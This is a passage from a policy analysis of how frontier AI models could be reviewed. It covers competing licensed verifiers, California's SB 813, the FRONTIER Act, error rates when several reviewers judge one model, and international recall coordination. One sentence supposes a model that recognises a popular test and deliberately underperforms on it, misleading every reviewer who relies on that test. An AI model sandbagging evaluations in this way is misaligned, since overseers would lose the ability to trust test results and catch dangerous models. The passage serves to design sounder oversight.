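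Mutual adjustment is also slow. Cities can negotiate over water for years, but a review body may have only hours to respond to an attack. It would make sense to let one centre suspend a hosted model immediately and have another decide whether the suspension continues, as in ARI's proposal for a court to review emergency orders after 72 hours. If a model's weights are to be published, the centres would have to agree beforehand on who can halt the release.

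## Licensed private verifiers in competition

Cities near Los Angeles could choose who supplied their police patrols. *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023) proposes a similar market for regulating AI, except that the regulated companies would choose and pay their regulators. Gillian Hadfield is an academic at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark works at Anthropic, one of the companies the scheme would cover. An early version, *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020), appeared nearly three years before ChatGPT.

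### How a regulatory market works

Hadfield and Clark think that governments can't turn laws into technical requirements fast enough to keep up with AI. Industry standards bodies have the expertise, but they aren't accountable to voters, and many of the choices are about values. For example, people disagree about what counts as discrimination by a hiring program in a way they don't about whether a steam boiler should explode.

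Under their proposal, the government decides what results it wants, either as a number, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, or as a principle, such as keeping the public confident in road safety. Private regulators, which may be companies or non-profits, work out how to get those results and apply for a licence. Every company in the regulated industry must buy the services of a licensed regulator, but can switch to another. The government audits the regulators and can suspend, restrict or revoke their licences.

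The private regulators would compete on cost and efficiency but not on how well they protect the public, because each must achieve the required results to keep its licence. The whole scheme depends on the government being able to tell when a regulator falls short of those results. Otherwise, it can't distinguish an efficient regulator from a lax one, and the lax one will probably win more customers.

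Competition among licensed private regulators is meant to attract investment in better ways of testing and monitoring AI, which Hadfield and Clark doubt the public sector will develop. A private regulator could also sell the same service in several countries, with a licence from each.

### One model, from choice of verifier to withdrawal

Halden is an invented developer in a country that bans the sale of frontier models without a certificate from a licensed verifier. The government requires a model's filters to block at least 99% of expert attackers' attempts to get past them.

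1. **Choice.** Three verifiers hold licences. One quotes eight weeks and $3 million. Another, Corvid, quotes five weeks and $2 million, and Halden hires it.
2. **Testing.** Corvid's testers succeed in 3% of attempts. Corvid withholds the certificate, which stops the launch unless Halden can get one elsewhere.
3. **Certificate.** Halden improves its filter, the rate falls to 0.8%, and Corvid issues the certificate. Halden launches the model.
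4. **Incident.** Four months later, criminals use the model to shut down a water plant. Corvid can suspend the certificate, which takes the model off the market. It may hesitate if Halden provides half its income, so the government needs an emergency power of its own.
5. **Withdrawal.** Corvid confirms the flaw and cancels the certificate. The government then retests other models that Corvid approved, finds that its testers kept reusing the same few prompts, and revokes its licence.

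Corvid's other clients now hold certificates from a disqualified verifier. Removing all their models at once would hurt many customers, even though the fault may affect only some of the models. The law could give those developers 60 days to find a new verifier while the government checks the riskiest models itself.

The American versions give verifiers much less power than Corvid has. In both the FRONTIER Act and California's new law, SB 813, the verifiers are independent verification organizations (IVOs).

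| Stage | Compulsory certificate | FRONTIER Act | California's SB 813 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before launch | The verifier, or the government in an emergency | The commerce secretary, if there is an imminent catastrophic risk | Only the developer |
| After an incident | The verifier or the government | The commerce secretary, on the same ground | Only the developer |
| After the verifier loses its licence | The government, if no other verifier takes over | The commerce secretary, on the same ground | Only the developer |

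Waiting for disasters would be a poor way to find careless verifiers. Suppose a verifier certifies ten models a year, each with a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe. It would operate for ten years, on average, before the first catastrophe. The government would therefore have to repeat some of the verifiers' tests, which requires much of the expertise that the market was meant to supply.

### What a favourable report earns

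Certification could give a developer access to the market, a defence in court or only a label. According to LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB813*, an earlier version of the California bill could have protected developers of certified models from liability through a legal presumption in their favour.

By July 2026 the bill instead proposed a seven-member commission that would write a minimum standard for legal compliance and an advanced standard for best practice (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 813*, 2026). The California Chamber of Commerce objected that no seven people could know enough to judge AI in medicine, finance, transport and every other field.

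The act that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September includes neither the presumption nor the commission. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a state agency will designate IVOs, but no developer has to hire one. If someone sues over harm from a model, an audit that followed the state's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. Certification therefore gives the developer a label and a report it can use as evidence, though the injured person can argue that the audit was superficial. The state must also say publicly that it endorses no model.

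California's law also sets no level of safety for models to reach, though Hadfield and Clark's scheme relies on such a level for democratic control. Applicants propose their own benchmarks. The agency can remove an IVO for reasons including conflicts of interest, false statements and incompetence, but bad results among the models the IVO assessed are not among the listed reasons.

The FRONTIER Act is closer to the original idea. The Commerce Department would license an IVO only after approving its plan for testing. Under the U.S. House text, the department would have to revoke the licence if models that the IVO had verified turned out to lack adequate protection. The IVO could keep its licence by showing that it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make, so IVOs would have a good reason to report problems in writing.

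A developer would have 14 days to answer an IVO's recommendations, and the IVO would then have seven days to say whether the answer was good enough. A negative opinion would not stop a launch, and a positive one would not give the developer a certificate, a right to sell or a defence in court.

Under the bill, if a model that an IVO had assessed caused a catastrophe, people could sue the IVO only for death or serious injury caused by its wilful misconduct. They would have to prove this by clear and convincing evidence. Some protection makes sense, because few firms would enter a business in which one mistake could bankrupt them. But with this much immunity, an IVO has little to lose except its licence.

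The bill's safety standard is also vague. It treats protection as adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Two honest IVOs could easily disagree about that, and a developer would have a reason to hire the more optimistic one.

Third Way's plan would require a favourable review before release. Sexton suggests either CAISI or licensed IVOs as the reviewer and doesn't choose between them. CAISI could use classified evidence more easily but has the usual risks of a federal agency, delay and political misuse. IVOs might be better at balancing safety against commercial pressures and less exposed to politics, but they could become "rubber stamps" for the companies paying them.

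### What is law in December 2026

Virginia acted first. The Virginia General Assembly's *Senate Bill No. 384* (2026) would originally have written IVOs into the state code. Legislators reduced it to a study, and the governor signed it in April, according to Fathom (2026), a group that campaigns for IVOs and sponsored California's bill. The Virginia General Assembly's *2026 Virginia Uncodified Acts* (2026) set a deadline of 1 November for the study. Fathom reports that Connecticut's legislature has also passed a voluntary pilot programme.

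| Proposal or law | Must developers hire a verifier? | What a favourable report earns | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hadfield and Clark's market | Yes | Compliance with the duty to be regulated | Academic proposal |
| SB 813, early version | No | Possible protection from liability | Replaced |
| SB 813, as signed | No | A label, and evidence in court | Law, in effect from January 2027 |
| Virginia's SB 384 | No | Nothing, as it only orders a study | Law |
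| Connecticut's HB 5222 | No | A finding that a product meets state standards | Passed by the legislature |
| FRONTIER Act | Yes, the largest | Nothing specific | Bill in the House |
| Third Way's plan | Yes, if IVOs are the reviewers | Permission to release | Policy proposal |

California's agency has until January 2028 to write its rules for IVOs, so the first IVOs may be more than a year away. Governor Newsom also signed AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, according to CIO Dive. DLA Piper (2026) noted that, as of July, Illinois had the only American AI law that requires outside audits. No American law yet requires frontier developers to get a licensed verifier's approval before launch, so there is no record of how such a market would work for AI.

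### Evidence from other markets in which the judged party pays

The main objection to regulatory markets is evaluator shopping, the search for a lenient reviewer. Credit ratings, which the sellers of securities usually pay for, offer some evidence. In its 2011 report, the US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that 83% of the mortgage securities that Moody's rated triple-A in 2006 were later downgraded. The collapse in house prices accounts for some of the downgrades, so the figure doesn't prove that the agencies were lenient to please their clients.

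Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, tested the effect of competition more directly by studying what happened as a third agency, Fitch, took business from Moody's and Standard & Poor's. The two older agencies' ratings rose and became less accurate at predicting default. This is a concern for regulatory markets, since more competition apparently made the agencies' judgements worse.

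The best evidence on how to fix the problem comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, which had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment with the state's pollution regulator and 473 plants. About half kept the usual system, in which each plant chose and paid its auditor. For the others, the researchers made several changes together:

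- They assigned auditors at random.
- They paid a fixed fee from a central pool.
- Independent engineers repeated a random sample of the measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more for accurate reports.

Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (fine particles such as soot). Independent measurements showed that 59% did. Auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the limit. The plants they audited also cut their pollution, presumably because they expected the regulator to learn the truth.

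The experiment can't show how much random assignment or central payment would have achieved alone, because the researchers introduced them together with the checks. The lesson may also apply imperfectly to AI. Engineers can measure a chimney's emissions with a probe and agree on the reading, but two competent teams may disagree about how dangerous a model is. That disagreement would make a dishonest AI verifier harder to catch, which if anything strengthens the case for removing its financial motive to cheat.

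### Remedies that keep some competition

California lets a developer pay its IVO at market rates but bans payments that depend on the result. The ban is sensible but easy to get around, because a developer unhappy with a report can hire another verifier the next year. Hadfield and Clark want switching to be easy to keep prices down, but this makes the problem worse. A regulator could require a developer to explain each switch, pass the old verifier's file to the new one, and automatically retest the next model the new verifier approves.

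Copying the Gujarat reforms would go further, with the government assigning verifiers and fixing their fees. Verifiers could still compete for future assignments. The government would secretly retest a sample of the models each verifier has reviewed and send more work to those whose results held up best. Verifiers would then profit from accuracy instead of leniency and would still have a reason to invent better tests. Developers would lose their choice of verifier, and with it some protection against one that is slow or incompetent, so they would need a way to ask for a replacement.

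### Whether five developers are enough for a market

Hadfield and Clark acknowledge that a market needs enough customers to support several regulators, and suggest limiting each regulator's market share. Frontier AI may have too few customers. The Institute for Security and Technology, in its commentary on OpenAI's blueprint, counts roughly five frontier developers. It argues that private assessors are useful when there is too much work for the government to do itself, as with assessing the cloud services that federal agencies buy. With so few developers, government assessors might be quicker to set up and easier to keep independent.

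Suppose a rule like the one ARI proposes capped each developer's share of a verifier's income at 25%. If all clients paid equal fees, a verifier would need at least four of them. If five developers each hired one verifier, the five contracts would be enough for only one verifier to meet the cap, and it would have a monopoly. If each developer hired two, the ten contracts would be enough for two verifiers.

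The small number of customers is a bigger obstacle than money. If a deep audit cost $3 million a year, in line with Brundage and colleagues' rough estimate, five developers would pay a total of $15 million, equal to CAISI's current budget. Sexton calls that too little for systematic testing and wants at least $100 million. The developers could afford far more, but three verifiers would each have to buy secure computers and compete for the same few experts.

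Verifiers could depend less on frontier developers by also assessing AI products for banks and hospitals, as California's law allows. But checking a hospital's scheduling software would give them little experience relevant to assessing the risk of biological weapons. The FRONTIER Act would have Congress's auditors report every year on how many IVOs exist, whether they can meet demand and how independent they are.

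The Institute for Security and Technology also considers a hybrid reasonable as the number of model versions and internal uses grows. ARI's phased plan would fit this approach because it starts with government examiners and adds private verifiers later. The government would already have its own test results to compare with the verifiers' results, which would help it spot a lenient verifier.

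## Several reviewers judging the same model

Licensed verifiers would join an already crowded system. A developer that launches a frontier model worldwide deals with several American federal agencies, California and the European Commission. From January 2027 it will also deal with New York and Illinois. Most of these authorities can demand documents, but very few can stop the launch.

### Who can do what in December 2026

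| Body | Demand information? | Test the model? | Advise the developer? | Fine? | Stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US export control office (BIS) | Yes | Through CAISI | Yes | Yes, for breaking export rules | Yes, on disputed legal grounds |
| CAISI | By agreement | By agreement | Yes | No | No |
| NSA and other agencies in the August framework | If the developer volunteers | If the developer volunteers | Yes | No | No |
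| California (SB 53) | Yes, set reports | No | No formal role | Up to $1 million per violation | No |
| New York (RAISE Act, from 2027) | Yes, set reports | No | No formal role | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | No |
| Illinois (SB 315, from 2027) | Yes, with audits from 2028 | No | Through auditors | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | No |
| European Commission | Yes | Yes | Yes | Up to 3% of global turnover | Yes, including recall |
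| UK AI Security Institute | By agreement | By agreement | Yes | No | No |
| Large buyers | By contract | Often, for their own uses | Yes | Only contract penalties | Only their own use |
| Insurers | As a condition of cover | Can ask for an outside test | Yes | No, but can raise premiums | No, but can refuse cover |
| Cloud providers | By contract | If the contract allows | Yes | Only contract penalties | Can stop hosting, if the contract allows |

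Private companies get their powers from contracts and use them when it suits their business. Of these companies, cloud providers come closest to being able to recall a model, because they can switch off the computers that run it. But Amazon, Google and Microsoft have all invested in leading developers and earn money by renting computers to them, so they have good reasons to keep the models running.

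The three state laws are very similar. Each covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and puts its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires those developers to follow a published framework, report on each new model by its launch, and regularly send the state a summary of risks from internal use, but no state official examines the model itself.

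New York's law, *An Act to amend the general business law* (New York State Senate, 2026), gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. A new office will receive the reports. In September, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (Spangler, 2026) reported that the governor had also raised the possibility of requiring a "kill switch". In November, the state's attorney general announced a separate unit to enforce the law, according to *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (EconoTimes, 2026).

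The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a yearly outside audit from 2028. Auditors can see unredacted documents, and they can't have a financial interest in the developer or receive a fee that depends on the result. But they check whether the developer has complied with the law and its own framework, so a developer could pass by following a weak framework.

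New York and Illinois also require large developers to file a disclosure statement before they deploy a model in the state. This requirement resembles a licence, but the Illinois statement mostly lists owners, addresses and contacts. Both states penalise developers $1,000 a day for not filing. That adds up to $365,000 a year, which would hardly deter a company with $500 million in revenue.

According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the three state laws amount to a de facto national standard. That makes compliance easier, but the laws also share gaps. All three count unauthorised access to a model's weights as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. If thieves copied the weights but had not yet hurt anyone, the developer might not have to report the theft to any of the three states.

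### Federal attempts to override the states

In December 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which directed the attorney general to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. The White House asked Congress for a single national standard in March 2026. In July, the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a proposed statement that federal rules can implicitly override conflicting state AI laws.

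Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) points out that none of these is a statute. Alan Butler, who heads the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), argues that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws. That seems right, although federal pressure may work without a court ruling. Colorado replaced its AI law with a weaker one in May, while xAI and the Justice Department were suing over the original.

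Congress can override state laws. The July version of the FRONTIER Act targeted SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315, all named in the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. In November, however, Trahan called for "floor preemption", which would replace weaker state laws but keep stricter ones. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) reports that Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January, which may improve that version's chances.

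A federal floor works only if someone can tell which law is stricter. Suppose a federal law required deeper audits than Illinois does but gave developers ten days to report incidents, while Illinois gives them 72 hours. A court comparing the laws as a whole might throw out the Illinois law, while a court comparing them provision by provision would keep the 72-hour deadline. Congress could avoid years of litigation by requiring courts to compare the laws provision by provision.

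### Three reviewers and one model

Adding reviewers can make a system safer, stricter or more lenient, depending on how many must object to stop a release. As an invented example, suppose that each of three reviewers misses 20% of dangerous models and wrongly objects to 10% of safe ones. Assume for now that their errors are independent, so that one reviewer's mistake doesn't make another's more likely.

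If any one reviewer can stop a release, a dangerous model gets through only if all three miss it, which has a probability of 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008, or 0.8%. But a safe model is released only if all three clear it, which happens 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 72.9% of the time. The other 27.1% of safe models are wrongly stopped.

If two of the three reviewers must agree to stop a model, a dangerous one gets through when all three miss the danger or exactly two do. There are three possible pairs, so the probability is 0.008 + 3 × 0.2² × 0.8 = 10.4%. The last two columns of the table below show each rule's results for 10,000 models, 200 of them dangerous, as in the earlier calculation for a single test.

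| Rule | Dangerous models missed | Safe models wrongly stopped | Dangerous models released, out of 200 | Safe models stopped, out of 9,800 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer decides alone | 20% | 10% | 40 | 980 |
| Any one of three can stop | 0.8% | 27.1% | 2 | 2,656 |
| Two must agree to stop | 10.4% | 2.8% | 21 | 274 |
| All three must agree to stop | 48.8% | 0.1% | 98 | 10 |

Requiring two reviewers to agree before stopping a release reduces both kinds of error compared with a single reviewer. Letting any one reviewer stop a release prevents about 19 more dangerous releases but stops about 2,380 more safe models. On these figures, letting one reviewer decide is worthwhile only if a dangerous release does more than about 124 times as much harm as wrongly stopping a safe model. That could easily be true of downloadable weights. For a hosted model, it may make sense to let any one reviewer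 impose a short suspension but require two to agree on a lasting one.

### Why separate tests matter more than extra reviewers

The assumption of independent errors is doing much of the work. Suppose that half the time all three reviewers get the same result, right or wrong, because they rely on the same test. The rest of the time their errors are independent. When any one can stop a release, the share of dangerous models missed is then

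0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 0.8% = 10.4%

Three reviewers who share a result half the time miss 10.4% of dangerous models, thirteen times the earlier figure. Using ten reviewers lowers this only to 10.0%, because all ten still fail together when the shared result is wrong. It also doubles the share of safe models wrongly stopped, from about 19% to 38%. If the original three shared a result only a tenth of the time, they would miss 2.7% of dangerous models.

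Reviewers can make the same errors without speaking to one another. They may use the same public benchmark, recruit from the same laboratories or depend on the same summary from the developer. A model that recognises a popular test and underperforms on it would mislead everyone who uses that test. It would be better for one team to study the weights, a second to attack the safeguards of the finished product and a third to search records of real use for incidents.

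Models with planted dangers, which an inspector general could use to check one review body, could also measure how often two teams miss the same dangers. Suppose two teams examine the same 100 models and each misses the danger in 20. If their errors are independent, they should both miss about four of the same ones. If they both miss the same 12, their errors have a correlation of about 0.5, and replacing one team's methods would probably help more than adding a third team.

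### Sharing evidence without sharing mistakes

Reviewers still need to share evidence, or each will demand the same documents and none will see all the evidence. The safest order is to share raw material first, including incident reports, logs and access to the same model version. Each team then tests the model and records its result before seeing the others' conclusions.

State law makes part of this exchange difficult. New York may send incident reports to other governmental entities. California and Illinois may send theirs to the federal government and appropriate state agencies, but it's unclear whether those include agencies in other states. New York could therefore warn California about an incident without being sure of getting a warning in return. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes sharing reports through a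 secure platform that financial regulators already use.

A lead reviewer would reduce duplication by collecting the file, keeping the timetable and acting as the developer's main contact. The developer shouldn't choose the lead, because it could pick a lenient one. Other reviewers should keep the right to run their own tests and object, because if they had to accept the lead's conclusions, the model would in effect have only one reviewer.

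With **mutual recognition**, one authority goes further and accepts another's rules, tests or decisions as good enough. If federal rules on incident reporting and outside audits are substantially equivalent to Illinois's own, the state must designate them. A developer can then follow the federal rules instead, but breaking them also violates Illinois law, so the state can still impose a fine. California and New York may accept equivalent federal rules on incident reporting.

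Recognising another country's approval of a model would be much riskier. If three countries each accepted approvals from the other two, a developer refused by one could apply to the next. The model would stay off the market only if all three refused it, so the reviewers in the example would miss 48.8% of dangerous models. To prevent this, the countries could require developers to disclose every earlier application, and could suspend automatic recognition after any refusal until the other authorities had read the reasons.

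### Conflicting orders

Two reviewers' orders conflict when obeying one means breaking the other, for example if one government demands test logs that another has classified. If one country allows a model and another bans it, the decisions differ but don't conflict, because the developer can obey both by withdrawing the model from the second country.

SB 53 doesn't apply to the extent that it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal body. The rule is clear, but it could let a federal agency and a developer avoid a state duty by writing a contract term that conflicts with that duty. Requiring that the state be told about any such term would at least make the practice visible.

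The EU has a more general procedure for data protection. The regulator in the country where a company has its main European base takes the lead, other national regulators can object, and a board representing all of them can settle the dispute with a binding decision. Ireland's draft decision on Meta's data transfers proposed no fine, but in 2023 the board required one, and the Irish regulator fined Meta €1.2 billion. The procedure relies on a shared law and court, which the United States and the EU don't have for AI.

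### Approved in America, recalled in Europe

Suppose an American review body, which doesn't yet exist, has approved a hosted model called Tern. Two months later, the European Commission's evaluators get Tern to write working attacks on hospital software, and the Commission orders a recall.

Without coordination, the developer blocks European users and keeps Tern running elsewhere. Criminals can still use Tern to attack European hospitals, either from a place like Texas or from Europe by disguising their location. American hospitals that use the same software may learn of the danger from the news.

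Under an emergency notice rule, the Commission would send its American counterpart the order, the model version, the prompts and the logs within hours. The Americans would have perhaps three days to repeat the test and either restrict Tern or explain in writing why they had not. Their answer should depend on why the two bodies disagreed:

- The Americans may have tested only in English, while the attack works in German. That is a mistake, and they should suspend the model too.
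- Both teams may find that the attack works in 3 of 200 attempts, but the EU allows 2 and the United States allows 5. Both decisions can stand, because the disagreement is about acceptable risk.
- The attack may work only on software that European hospitals use. The American body would then have to count harm to foreigners, or it would have little reason to act.

The two governments could agree that when one recalls a model, the other automatically suspends it while its own staff repeat the test. This would protect the public better than a local block, but it would also let each government take a rival's products offline abroad during a trade dispute. The agreement could limit automatic suspensions to a short list of dangers, such as attacks on critical systems. It could also require evidence that the other side can reproduce, and it could forbid a second suspension based on the same evidence.

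None of this would help if Tern's weights were already public. The authorities would have to exchange results before any weights were published, and an objection from any one of them would have to delay the release everywhere.

### An American-led forum and certified countries

OpenAI's Sam Altman has proposed an international forum led by the United States. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, the forum would certify countries, companies and safety standards, and use access to frontier models and markets to encourage compliance. Axios compares the idea to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear programmes.

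The plan's one real strength is that it offers countries something they want in return for accepting limits. But a country that has its own frontier models, or is content with downloadable ones, has little reason to accept. American leadership is also a problem for the forum's independence, since most of the companies under review are American and the US government could withdraw access over an unrelated dispute. Published criteria and an appeal to judges from several countries would make the forum easier to trust.

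Certifying countries is a separate idea that doesn't require American leadership. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), for example, audits how well governments oversee aviation and leaves them to inspect the airlines. An AI equivalent could check whether a national reviewer had enough staff, ran its own tests and acted on the results. It wouldn't need to hold every developer's secrets, so it would be a less attractive target for spies.

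In *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, Ho, Barnhart and colleagues describe a governance organisation partly modelled on ICAO and the IAEA that would set standards, help countries apply them and possibly monitor compliance. They warn that AI may change faster than the standards and that countries may see little reason to join. If a country's reviewer approved one dangerous model, cancelling the country's certificate could also shut out every developer there, including careful ones, so the organisation would need milder penalties, such as extra checks on new approvals.

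### The UN scientific panel

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, with 40 expert members. The panel summarises research in an annual report meant to inform policy without prescribing it. It has no power to approve, restrict or recall a model.

The obvious precedent is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). The literature review *International AI Institutions* lists several doubts about copying it. The IPCC followed almost two decades of international scientific assessments. Climate researchers also have rich public data, whereas companies control much of the evidence about AI. Experts agree less about some AI risks, so a panel might expose their disagreements without resolving them.

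An annual report would come too late for most release decisions. The panel could still help review bodies by comparing their test methods and pointing out dangers they all overlook. It might also give small countries an assessment that doesn't come from a developer or a developer's home government.

### A coordinator for risks across the industry

Even perfect reviews of individual models could miss a danger that builds up across several companies. Mehta takes a lesson from the 2008 financial crisis, after which regulators began to watch for risks spreading between banks as well as weaknesses inside each one. Mehta's proposal starts with models that developers use internally, since these are often the most capable and the least regulated.

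Developers, evaluators and researchers would send reports in a standard format to a government coordinator. The coordinator would pass each report to specialists in hacking, biology, loss of control or model theft, who would have agreed in advance how to respond. It would also look for patterns that no single company can see, such as the same jailbreak working on two developers' models within a short period.

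Mehta would adjust safety requirements using three measures. The first, Effective Compute-at-Risk, estimates how much damage a misbehaving model could spread:

ECAR = *C* × *A* × *R*

Here *C* is the model's effective training compute, *A* is its autonomy, and *R* is the share of users and other systems it can reach. *A* and *R* range from 0 to 1. If a developer connects a model to more of its systems and *R* rises from 0.1 to 0.4, the score quadruples even though the model hasn't changed. The developer would then have to test more, tighten access or slow the rollout.

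The second measure counts hours of expert testing, adjusted for the testers' independence and access. In the example scoring, 200 hours of ordinary queries by a fully independent team count as 40, while 50 hours with access to the model's weights count as 50. Mehta would also discount hours spent repeating attacks that others have already exhausted, which would reward evaluators for finding different tests. The third measure scores how consistently a model behaves safely under pressure.

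Each country would have its own coordinator, linked to the others by a common reporting format and mutual recognition. Mehta suggests BIS and CAISI for the United States, the AI Office for the EU and the AI Security Institute for Britain. The American choice is awkward because BIS issued the June order against Anthropic, and developers might hesitate to volunteer damaging information to an office that can use it to shut down their models. To prevent abuse, Mehta proposes legal limits on how officials use the reports, along with court review and an expiry date.

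The scores also need to be treated with caution, as Mehta accepts that critics could call them "estimates layered on estimates". There are no accounting rules for autonomy or reach, as there are for a bank's loans. Companies could also tune their models to score well without making them safer. A pilot could begin with shared incident reports and alerts about common jailbreaks, which would be useful even if the scores were not.
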